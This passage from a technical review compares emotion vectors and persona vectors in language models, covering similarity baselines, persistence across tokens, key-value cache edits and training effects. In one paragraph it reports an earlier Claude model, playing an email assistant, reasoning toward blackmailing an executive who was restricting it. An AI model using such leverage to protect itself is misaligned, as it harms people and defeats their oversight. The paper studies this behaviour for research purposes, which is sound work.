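*PERSONA*'s vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, the part of one that lies along the other has length 0.75 and makes up about 56% of the squared length (0.75² ≈ 0.56). The remaining part is almost as long, at √0.44 ≈ 0.66. Two vectors this similar can therefore still differ enough for one to carry information that the other does not.

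The experimenter should subtract in one direction only. Suppose they remove *v* from *u*, remove *u* from *v*, and compare the two remainders. The dot product is

(*u* − *cv*) · (*v* − *cu*) = −*c*(1 − *c*²)

Each remainder has a squared length of 1 − *c*², and the cosine similarity between the two remainders is −*c*. If the original vectors have a similarity of 0.74, their remainders have a similarity of −0.74. The subtraction alone produces this apparent opposition.

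*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) applies a version of this to three vectors for different parts of an empathetic reply. The researchers removed the part of each vector that a combination of the other two could reproduce, then recalculated the similarities and steered with the remainders. The problem just described affects the recalculated similarities but not the steering test. The researchers also rescaled each remainder to a matched length before steering, so a weaker effect could not be due simply to a shorter vector.

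A measured overlap also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. The figure of 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Comparing 171 emotions with 240 traits gives 41,040 pairs, and the largest similarity among that many random pairs would be about 0.07.

The baseline is much higher for testing whether a mixture of emotion vectors can reproduce a persona vector. After the overall mean is subtracted, the 171 emotion vectors span at most 170 independent directions. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have about 4% (170/4,096) of its squared length in that space, so the best mixture of emotions would match it with a cosine similarity of about 0.2. A persona vector's match is evidence of overlap only if it is clearly higher than that.

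Comparison with random directions is also too easy a test, because a model's activity is not spread evenly over its dimensions. The components of Lu and colleagues' role space make up less than a tenth of the dimensions in each model, but they account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activity on ordinary replies. Any two vectors computed from real text are likely to share some of these high-variation dimensions. A stricter baseline would use vectors extracted in the same way from concepts that are neither emotions nor traits, such as cooking and gardening, or from stories with shuffled labels.

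Noise in the vectors limits how high a similarity can go. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a speech model. The researchers computed each emotion's direction twice, once from five of ten speakers and once from the other five. The two "angry" directions had a similarity of 0.65, while "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other had a similarity of 0.60. The method can therefore barely tell these two emotions apart, although 0.60 alone might suggest that they are related but distinct. "Sad" was easy to distinguish, since the similarity between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its similarity with the nearest other emotion.

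About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same voices for both directions. Similarly, in text, the two sets of vectors may share features unrelated to emotion or character if the emotion stories and persona answers cover the same topics, or if the same language model wrote both.

### Why a right angle does not show that two concepts are separate

Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion vectors from dialogues and found that those for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's. Within each group, the vectors were much the same whether the emotion belonged to a person or an AI assistant, and generic characters gave the same pattern. The model therefore uses different directions for the same emotion depending on whether whoever has it is speaking.

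The two sets of vectors were nevertheless organized alike. The researchers measured how similar all 171 emotions were to one another within each set, and the results closely matched. If fear is close to panic and far from joy among the current speaker's emotions, the same is true among the other speaker's. The model appears to represent the same relationships between emotions twice, using different directions for each speaker.

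The valence-like axis in trait space could be another such copy. Similar layouts for emotions and traits would not establish that they share directions. Geng and colleagues found that the table of similarities among their model's traits correlated at 0.77 with a table made from millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and at 0.71 after they removed comparisons between near-synonyms. Human ratings are not vectors in the model, so the two tables can match only in layout.

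A test for overlap between emotion vectors and a trait such as sycophancy should include the model's vectors for both the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. A flattering reply depends on what the user feels and wants to hear, so a sycophancy vector might overlap with the vector for the other speaker's love or fear even if it is at right angles to the vector for the current speaker's.

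Different directions can also have the same effect on the output. Suppose that steering along *v* changes the output, and that *n* is a vector of the same length, at right angles to *v*, which has no effect. Then *v* + *n* and *v* − *n* have identical effects, but

(*v* + *n*) · (*v* − *n*) = ‖*v*‖² − ‖*n*‖² = 0

so they are exactly at right angles. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that large models have many such ineffective directions. Their proof treats the effect of steering as linear, which is a reasonable approximation for small pushes.

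The experiments are less convincing than the mathematics. The researchers extracted two vectors for each of five traits, one from the difference in activity between contrasting prompts and the other from the direction in which activity on those prompts varied most. The similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and steering with either gave nearly the same scores for the trait. But the lowest similarity was for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, where two vectors that point in partly opposite directions should move sentiment in opposite directions. The similar scores may mean that neither vector moved sentiment very far.

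Frising and Balcells compared their regression directions with the directions of greatest variation in the same activity, and found that the two directions for the same Big Five trait were almost at right angles. They doubt that the second kind of direction contains trait information, because it came out similar for different traits. Many other directions could fit the scores as well as the regression directions do, because Frising and Balcells averaged the activity of all characters with the same score. Ten questions answered on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different totals, so the regression had at most 41 averages to fit, each containing 8,192 numbers.

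The strongest experimental evidence comes from *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026). They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with Lu and colleagues' vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, and compared the effects with those of a sycophancy vector built specifically from sycophantic and honest answers. Each model chose between two answers to a philosophical question after the user had stated an opinion. On average, the role vectors reduced the preference for the user's answer 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet the similarity between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

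The small overlap can't account for these effects. In Qwen, the role vectors had a similarity of at most about 0.11 with the sycophancy vector, so a 200-unit push along a role vector moved the activity at most about 22 units along the sycophancy direction. The purpose-built sycophancy vector moved it the full 200 units and had almost the same effect. In Gemma, the overlap had the wrong sign, so steering toward the critical roles should, if anything, have pushed the activity slightly toward sycophancy.

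Steering with random vectors also made Qwen less sycophantic, so part of its response may be a general reaction to disturbance. Random vectors had little effect in Gemma, so its smaller figure of 68% is better evidence. Kelkar and colleagues say the angle shows that the directions differ but doesn't show that the mechanisms do, since later layers may produce the same change from steering along either one. Likewise, an emotion vector at right angles to a sycophancy vector could still change how much a model flatters people.

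### Why overlap does not show that they are the same

Prompts that share a valence can produce similar vectors even when they are otherwise very different. *Under Pressure* (2026) examines how small language models respond to prompts with different emotional framings, including urgency, shame, curiosity and a need for approval. The vectors for approval and urgency had a similarity of 0.957, although the prompts were worded quite differently. The main axis of variation aligned closely (0.951) with the split between positive and negative framings. Seven framings are too few to show much about what else distinguishes approval from urgency, but something the two share seems to dominate a model's response to both.

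The researchers measured every framing relative to a calm prompt, which may also have raised the similarity. If three vectors *a*, *b* and *c* have equal length and are at right angles, then *a* − *c* and *b* − *c* have a similarity of 0.5 because both contain −*c*. The baseline can't explain everything, since curiosity and urgency had a similarity of −0.252. Persona vectors don't all share one baseline, but their opposites often have something in common, such as being polite and helpful.

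The published figures allow a rough estimate of how similar valence alone could make emotion and trait vectors. Suppose a typical emotion vector has 26% of its squared length along a valence axis, as in Sofroniew and colleagues' first component, and a typical trait vector has 22% along the same axis, as in Geng and colleagues' second. If both point toward the pleasant end and have nothing else in common, their similarity is √(0.26 × 0.22), or about 0.24, which is 15 times the spread for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

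An experimenter can remove the valence axis from both vectors and compare what is left. If the two vectors have similarities of *a* and *b* with the axis and *c* with each other, the new similarity is

(*c* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *c* = 0.5 and *a* = *b* = 0.6, the similarity falls to 0.22. The remaining similarity might still come from another shared feature, so the experimenter would have to repeat the step for writing style and topic. Distinguishing a positive emotion from mere compliance also requires a steering experiment.

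Shared style could explain some of the odder similarities among traits. The vectors for outgoing and careless have a similarity of 0.64 in *PERSONA*, although being outgoing does not make someone careless. Outgoing and careless replies may both be chatty and informal. For the positive similarity between nervous and careless, the paper suggests that descriptions of anxious people in the training text may often mention poor attention or clumsiness. No one has tested either explanation directly, and the similarities alone are not enough to choose between them.

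### Persona and style as a model for the test

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a controlled comparison to test whether a model's representation of a reckless or cautious speaker is only a representation of writing style. Emotions and traits still need this kind of comparison.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral system prompt, then ran that response through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical in both runs, any difference in activity over its words had to come from what the prompt said about the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. Nadaf then used the same procedure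 with other prompts to get corresponding sets of directions for style and topic.

A set of directions spans a subspace of the activation space. One way to measure the overlap between two *k*-dimensional subspaces is to take *k* perpendicular directions that span the first, find the share of each direction's squared length that lies in the second, and average the shares. The overlap is 1 when the subspaces are the same and 0 when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For random subspaces, it is *k*/*d* on average, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the activation space.

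| Comparison | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in one domain and persona in another | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style in one domain and style in another | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Persona and style, each combined across domains | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona and topic, each combined across domains | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

The persona and style subspaces have an overlap of 0.182, which is more than 100 times the value for random subspaces and corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.43. Persona directions from different domains overlap with one another almost three times as much as persona overlaps with style, and about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. Nadaf had decided in advance to treat an overlap below 0.30 as evidence that the two were distinct, and concluded that persona is a separate structure with a stylistic component.

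The result covers one model and one contrast, between recklessness and caution. The method isolates the effect of a description in the system prompt, whereas ordinary persona vectors also reflect the content of the model's answers. This helps in comparing emotions with traits because the same procedure works for both. An experimenter could run identical replies through a model after prompts that describe the speaker as frightened at the moment, as a generally fearful person, or as writing informally. Any differences between the three sets of directions would then come only from the descriptions.

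Most of what is needed to compare the published kinds of vectors already exists for one model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* came with emotion vectors for it, and Lu and colleagues have released role vectors. Lu and colleagues' vectors come from layer 22 of 46, and Hollowell found that the layout of emotions changes quickly between layers 22 and 26 before settling. Measuring only at layer 22 might therefore miss an overlap that appears a few layers later.

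The experimenter would compute each set of directions twice, using different story topics for the emotions and different questions for the personas, to measure how much two versions of the same set overlap. If the emotion and persona sets overlapped almost as much, the model would be using largely the same directions for both. If they overlapped far less than that but still well above chance, as persona and style did, the experimenter would then remove valence from both sets and measure the remaining overlap.

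## How long each signal lasts across tokens

If persona vectors are steadier than emotion vectors, their projections should vary less over a stretch of text. Emotion projections mostly rise and fall with the content of a conversation. There is less evidence about persona projections, and some of it suggests that they also vary.

### Emotion vectors follow the text

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message about a wedding anniversary. The user wrote that things in their marriage had lately been "really hard" in one version and "really good" in the other. The rest of the message, identical in both, said they were throwing a big party the next day and asked what they should do. In the model's early layers, the "happy" projection differed between the versions at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all afterwards. In the late layers, the difference peaked at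 "throwing", remained small but visible through the description of the party, and then became large at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

The difference grew at the colon, probably because the model was about to write two different replies, one celebrating with a happy couple and one advising a struggling couple. A signal that faded with distance would have been weakest there, because the colon is the token furthest from "hard" or "good".

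Emotion projections at the colon also predict the tone of the reply. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from someone cheerfully planning to drive all night after 24 hours without sleep. They measured projections at the end of the user's message, at the colon, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Projections in the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the user's last token. So within a few tokens, the vectors had largely switched from the user's emotion to the one the model was about to express. Because the measurements stopped after 20 tokens, they can't show how long that tone lasts.

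An emotion's projection can also fall and later rise again. Each of 16 short texts described two people with different emotions, then mentioned both again in a later sentence. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" projection rose in the later layers, while the projection for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" has no emotional content, so the model must have retrieved the friend's calm from earlier in the text. A low projection therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

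Emotion projections can stay high through a long passage if the emotion remains relevant throughout. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant and discovered that the executive who was restricting it was having an affair. The "desperate" projection was low during routine emails and jumped when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair private. It was high again while the model reasoned toward blackmail, and fell when the model answered a friendly email from the chief executive.

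### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story-based vectors come from text that displays an emotion, so they might miss an emotion that a character has but isn't showing. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a probe that would detect such hidden emotions. They generated dialogues in five conditions, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard classification method, to identify which of 15 emotions the character had from the model's activity during that character's turns. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067.

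| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story | 0.760 |
| Discusses other people | 0.826 |

Even the lowest accuracy is almost six times chance, but the researchers did not trust the probe. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages where it responded most strongly had little recognizable emotional content, and even there the responses were very weak. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Such quirks would have raised its test scores, because the test dialogues were a held-out tenth of the same set.

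There are two further reasons for doubt. The probe did better when characters discussed other people than when they openly expressed their own emotion, which is odd for a probe meant to detect the character's emotion. Also, if the model can attend to the preamble's description of the character's sadness at every later token, a probe could succeed by picking up that description, even if the activity itself contains no lasting sadness.

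Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that if the model has a lasting emotional state, it either represents the state nonlinearly, which a single direction can't capture, or keeps it in the stored keys and values and recalls it through attention when needed. Recall would explain why the friend's calm returned at the word "her". The model would then not need to keep a character's sadness active to use it later, just as it doesn't need to keep the character's name active. The failed search is only weak evidence that no continuously active state exists, since the researchers tried one kind of probe on one model.

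### Reading the user's emotion hundreds of tokens later

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found a trace of emotion that lasted for hundreds of tokens. They gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B short Reddit-style messages, each labeled with one of six emotions or as neutral, and had the models write replies of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the emotion of the user's original message from the model's activity at a single token of the reply and that token's position.

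The probe could still detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded faster. Zhang and Zhong plot the probe's accuracy from the start of the reply to token 400. They say joy has a much shorter "half-life" than the negative emotions, but they don't calculate half-lives, so the paper gives no decay rate to compare with other studies.

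These results are compatible with those of Sofroniew and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Sofroniew and colleagues read a single direction for each emotion, while Zhang and Zhong's probe could use anything in the activity that reveals what the user felt. Suppose a frightened user reports a break-in, and 300 tokens later the model is calmly listing ways to secure a door. The projection onto the "afraid" direction might be near zero, but the probe could still detect the user's fear from the subject of the reply.

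Another of their experiments supports this reading. A judge model classified the emotion in each reply and found anger in only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry users. Yet anger was one of the emotions the probe could detect for longest. Qwen3-4B answered 81% of joyful messages with joy, but the probe soon stopped detecting joy, possibly in part because the model was cheerful with almost everyone. Only 37% of its joyful replies were to joyful users, so a cheerful reply is weak evidence of how the user felt.

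The probe may also have detected a separate representation of the user's emotion, since Sofroniew and colleagues found different directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. Two controls would help distinguish the explanations. One is to train a classifier on the words of the reply alone. If it does as well as the probe, the wording is enough to explain the result. The other is to keep the reply, replace the user's message with a neutral one, and run the text through the model again. Any drop in accuracy would show how much the probe relied on information the model retrieved from the user's message.

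### How steady a persona is

Lu and colleagues tracked a model's persona over whole conversations, with a second model playing the user. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns of coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk or philosophical discussion about AI, and there were 100 conversations of each kind. The model under study had no system prompt, so it had no instructions about its character. Its replies stayed near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis during coding and writing help but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models studied, whichever of three other models played the user.

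Although the persona drifts slowly, the model seems to set it largely anew in response to the latest message, much as emotion projections follow the current text. The researchers turned each of about 15,000 user messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning, and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If the persona had inertia, with each message adding a push to all the earlier ones, the embeddings should have predicted the movement better than the position.

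This is inconclusive because successive messages in a conversation tend to be alike. A user who is distressed at turn 9 was probably distressed at turn 8, so the latest message also carries information about earlier ones. A better test would put the same message at the end of different conversations.

Lu and colleagues came close to testing this in a separate experiment. In the first turn, the model played one of 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful requests, and the same requests followed every first turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful response in the second turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the persona may not have lasted in the model's activity, because the role instruction was in the system prompt, where the model could still attend to it.

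The same confound affects most persona research because a trait instruction usually stays in the context for the whole conversation, while the event that causes an emotion usually appears once and gets further back as the text continues.

Turn averages can't show whether a persona signal is steady from token to token, and few studies have looked at that scale. According to Beckmann and Butlin, when a model drifts into claiming to be conscious, its position on the Assistant Axis fluctuates within a range from token to token. They compare this to changes in a person's mood, which don't change the person's identity. The personality features in *From Representations to Behaviors* look even less steady, since they peak on particular words or at the ends of clauses. They also respond to paraphrases of the same text, so they aren't just detecting particular words. However, the study traced these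 features over written examples of behavior, not over a model's own conversation.

A small blog study, *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), tracked persona-style vectors within and across Qwen3-14B's replies. A simulated user became more cynical, depressed or sadistic with each message. With the cynical user, the model's "cynical" signal rose to about the user's level after three turns. With the depressed user, the "caring" signal stayed strong. With the sadistic user, the model played along until the eighth turn and then objected. In some later replies, the moving average of "concerned" rose slightly toward the end. The study averaged only two conversations per topic, so the details are uncertain. But the changes resemble those in emotion vectors, even though the study's vectors came from instructions to show a trait.

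### What stored keys and values carry forward

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on how a persona gets from one reply to the next. Both used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation in which the model gradually began to claim that it was conscious. In one experiment, they stopped the drift along the Assistant Axis, but only while the model was writing its replies. During the user's messages, the projection onto the axis followed almost the same path as without the intervention. The model apparently doesn't hold its persona on this axis while it reads. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it uses the axis to represent the user instead.

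In the other experiment, they left the text of the conversation unchanged but edited the keys and values the model stored for its earlier replies, shifting them toward the assistant end of the axis by about 15% in layers 32 to 47. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On twelve other questions, a judge rated the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

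So stored activity can change a later persona even when the transcript stays the same. The edit added activity that the model would not otherwise have had, so it doesn't show how much stored activity normally contributes. Still, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed this kind of recall for emotions. Emotion and persona signals could both disappear from the residual stream and return when they are relevant.

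In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic edit. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer as Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and asked why a sourdough starter had died. At every step, they overwrote the keys and values in layers 9 to 20 with those from a separate run in which the model played Priya, a nervous, apologetic graduate of a coding course. The model began to write like Priya, using 15.5 of her typical expressions per 100 words, such as "um" and "I'm so sorry".

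To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers generated three 150-token replies. Priya's expressions appeared 16.7 times per 100 words in the first 40 words and 11.9 times per 100 words over the whole reply. When the model played Priya without the edit, the figures were 17.5 and 11.7, so the edited persona lasted about as well as the ordinary one. But the researchers renewed the edit at every token, so the result doesn't show how long a single change would last. Priya's description was also in the context of the run that supplied the keys and values. And because Priya is nervous by character, counting her expressions doesn't distinguish an anxious trait from a passing state of anxiety.

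In a control experiment, the researchers ran the same words through the model under both system prompts, then replaced Nurse Reyes's keys and values with Priya's. Activity at layer 28 still moved to Priya's side, by nearly as much as before (3.60 compared with 3.83 on their scale). The stored keys and values therefore carry information about the persona beyond the words the persona wrote.

Sun and colleagues also pushed the activity toward Priya at a single layer, 24 or 28, at each token. By the next token, the activity had moved back by about the same amount. They describe this as the model restoring its original state, but it would happen with almost any direction. At the next token, activity at layer 28 depends on keys and values that the model computed from lower layers, before the push, so the push can affect it only by changing which word the model writes. This rapid reset is therefore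 not evidence that personas are short-lived, and an emotion vector should reset in the same way.

### Measuring both signals on the same text

No study appears to have tracked emotion and persona projections token by token on the same transcripts. The natural measure for such a test is autocorrelation, which shows how well a signal at one token predicts the same signal *k* tokens later. If *a*ₜ is the projection at token *t* and *ā* is its average, the autocorrelation at a lag of *k* tokens is

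ρ(*k*) = E[(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*a*ₜ₊ₖ − *ā*)] / E[(*a*ₜ − *ā*)²]

where E stands for the average over all tokens. In the simplest case, the correlation shrinks by the same factor φ with each token, so ρ(*k*) = φᵏ. It then falls to half after

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln φ

tokens. A per-token correlation of 0.9 gives a half-life of about 7 tokens, or a short phrase. A correlation of 0.99 gives about 69 tokens, or a few sentences.

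Real signals are unlikely to be this simple. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the autocorrelation of the whole activity vector in five open models on ordinary text. It fell slowly as the distance between tokens grew, with a long tail, and in deeper layers it leveled off above zero. Shuffling the tokens' positions within each text removed the tail but not the plateau, because the plateau reflects the text's average, which doesn't depend on token order.

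This makes a single half-life misleading. The table below compares four made-up signals.

| Signal | ρ(1) | ρ(20) | ρ(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades with φ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Fades with φ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 90% constant within each transcript, 10% fades with φ = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 50% random noise, 50% fades with φ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The percentages are shares of the signal's variance. The changing part of the mostly constant signal has a half-life of 7 tokens, and the rest never fades, but an experimenter who looked only at neighboring tokens would estimate a half-life of 69 tokens for the whole signal. A trait instruction could produce this pattern by raising the projection throughout some transcripts and lowering it throughout others. The noisy signal has a half-life of 69 tokens beneath the noise, but the same method would give an estimate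 of one token. The experimenter should therefore plot the whole curve, with and without subtracting each transcript's average.

To measure how much a trait instruction contributes to the persona signal's persistence, the experimenter would generate conversations under the instruction, then run the same text through the model with and without the instruction. The experimenter would do the same for emotions, using an instruction such as "you are frightened right now". If, for example, the persona projection has a half-life of 69 tokens with the instruction and 7 without it, the instruction accounts for most of the apparent persistence. If the half-life is still 69 without the instruction, and the emotion projection's is 7, the persona signal does last longer than the emotion signal.

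The conversations must also vary in content. If a malicious persona gives malicious advice in every sentence, its projection will be steady because the text is consistently malicious. The persona should also answer questions about topics like recipes and train times, where malice is unlikely to show.

Several other choices could create a false difference:

- Both kinds of vector should come from the same layer, since Cagnetta and Acevedo found that signals last longer in deeper ones.
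- The experimenter should analyze the user's and the assistant's tokens separately, because the model may represent the user's fear along a different direction once the reply begins.
- Vectors for unrelated concepts, such as cooking, would show how long any signal lasts on the same text.
- The test needs many long transcripts. With a per-token correlation of 0.99, 1,000 tokens pin down a signal's average only about as well as 5 independent measurements would. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 53.

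Autocorrelation covers only what is visible in the residual stream. To test whether the model recalls a signal from earlier tokens, an experimenter could edit the stored keys and values once, at a few early tokens, using the "afraid" direction in some runs and a trait direction such as "sycophantic" in others. They could then let the model write without further edits and measure how many tokens each effect lasts.

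## What training and fine-tuning change in each

Training can affect an emotion or trait direction in three ways. The direction can turn, so that the model represents fear along a different line in activation space. The usual level can shift, so that the model's activations lie further along the fear direction whatever the topic. The response can also change, so that a frightening message raises the projection onto the fear direction by more or less than before.

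### Telling the changes apart

Suppose a model's activation space has two dimensions, and its activations average (1, 2) on neutral messages and (5, 2) on frightening ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the fear direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0), and the two averages have projections of 1 and 5 onto it. A researcher then fine-tunes the model and measures again.

| What fine-tuning did | Activity, neutral | Activity, frightening | Projections on the old direction | Similarity of new and old directions |
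|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | 1 and 5 | 1 |
| Turned the direction | (1, 2) | (4.2, 4.4) | 1 and 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Shifted the usual level | (3, 2) | (7, 2) | 3 and 7 | 1 |
| Shrank the response | (1, 2) | (4.2, 2) | 1 and 4.2 | 1 |

A turned direction and a weaker response look the same when measured along the old direction, so the researcher has to recompute the direction from the fine-tuned model to tell them apart. If the direction has turned, the new one has a similarity of 0.8 with the old one, and the gap between neutral and frightening messages is still 4. The researcher can recognize a shift in the usual level only by including neutral messages. If the researcher tests only frightening messages, a rise from 5 to 7 could also be a stronger response to danger.

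Beckmann and Butlin describe a simple way fine-tuning can shift the usual level, which is by adding the same vector to the residual stream every time the model runs. If that vector lies along a persona direction, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. Because directions overlap, one added vector can change the readings for a trait and dozens of emotions at once. A joint change is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them as one thing.

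### Both kinds of direction form during pretraining

The evidence from open models is against the idea that emotions come from pretraining and traits from post-training. That idea is plausible because novels and forum posts are full of feelings, and developers shape an assistant's character during post-training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors may have existed even earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The steering effect for evil leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the effect for humor was barely present at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humor takes more skill with language.

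The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Some of that gap may be noise, since fewer answers passed the judge's filter early on. The early vectors still steered the finished assistant, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction has stayed the same.

OLMo's post-training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor one of two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a program's check. The researchers steered the model after each stage with vectors from the base model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell mainly during DPO, and reinforcement learning caused little further weakening.

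These results measure how much steering along a direction changes the model's behavior, not how active the direction normally is. DPO might therefore have lowered the usual level of "evil" or made later layers less sensitive to it. Supervised fine-tuning made steering toward evil more effective. The researchers attribute this to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but they extracted these vectors from the base model, so a change in how the model responds to steering seems more likely.

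The layout of emotion vectors also exists before post-training. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. In each pair, the table of similarities among the 171 emotions was nearly identical before and after tuning, with an agreement above 0.99. At every size, tuning slightly strengthened the main axis's correlation with pleasantness and weakened the second axis's correlation with arousal. These changes were below the preset threshold of 0.15, which the paper describes as stricter than necessary. "Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the emotions that moved most at every size.

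The directions may have changed during tuning even if their layout matches. A base model and its tuned version have the same number of dimensions, so a researcher could check by computing the similarity between the "afraid" direction before and after tuning, and doing the same for each persona vector.

On present evidence, emotion and trait directions can't be distinguished by training stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues see their results as support for the persona selection model, a theory in which pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters and post-training brings out one of them. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations* connects its findings on emotions to the same theory. If this theory is right, post-training would mostly change how active the existing directions are.

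### A lasting shift in Claude's emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues measured how emotion activity in the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from that in its base model, on both neutral and emotionally charged prompts. The charged prompts included lavish praise, a user saying they had stopped talking to most people because only the model understood them, and a question about how Claude feels about Anthropic retiring it. The researchers took the measurements at the colon after "Assistant".

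Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad. It lowered those for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The model's replies changed similarly. When a user called it basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered and modestly disagreed, while the post-trained model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

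Post-training's changes to the emotion readings on neutral prompts had a correlation of 0.90 with its changes on charged prompts, so it made much the same adjustment regardless of what the prompt was about. In this respect, the emotion directions are somewhat trait-like. Latent state-trait theory describes behavior as a stable level plus a response to the situation. In those terms, post-training raised the stable level of "brooding", though a particular message can still move the reading above or below that level. A single emotion vector can therefore carry both a lasting disposition, measured by its average reading, and a passing state, measured by how the reading moves.

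The correlation compares the pattern of the changes and ignores their size. Suppose training moves "brooding" by +2 and "playful" by −2 on neutral prompts, and by +3 and −3 on charged ones. The correlation is 1, although a third of the change on charged prompts is a change in how the model responds to them. In Claude, the changes were somewhat larger on charged prompts, so post-training probably altered how the model responds to those prompts as well as its usual level of each emotion.

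The researchers used the same emotion vectors for both models, so some of the measured change could also have arisen because the directions themselves rotated. They assume the vectors keep their meaning, citing evidence in Anthropic's documentation for Sonnet 4.5 that representations are stable across post-training.

A third difficulty is that a change unrelated to emotion could also produce a correlation near 0.90. If post-training added one constant vector to all of the model's activity, such as one for a more measured writing style, every emotion reading would change by its overlap with that vector, and the pattern of changes would be nearly the same on every prompt. The tone of the replies suggests that more than style changed, but measuring vectors for unrelated concepts on the same prompts would be a better check.

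Other models don't show the same shift. The Gemma 2 study used neutral dialogues and found that tuning the 27B model lowered "nostalgic", "regretful" and "guilty" most, while it raised "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and "anxious". These changes correlated only weakly with those in the two smaller models (0.23 and 0.17). They were at most weakly related to the changes in Claude, though that comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and token positions. The layout of emotions looks much the same from model to model, but the usual level of each emotion seems to depend on the particular model and how its developer trained it.

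### Fine-tuning toward a trait

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst errors.

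The researchers then had each fine-tuned model answer 50 neutral questions and projected its activity onto eight persona vectors. The more wrong the training answers were, the more the projections shifted, with the largest shifts for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. Because the questions were neutral, fine-tuning seems to have changed the models' usual levels of those traits.

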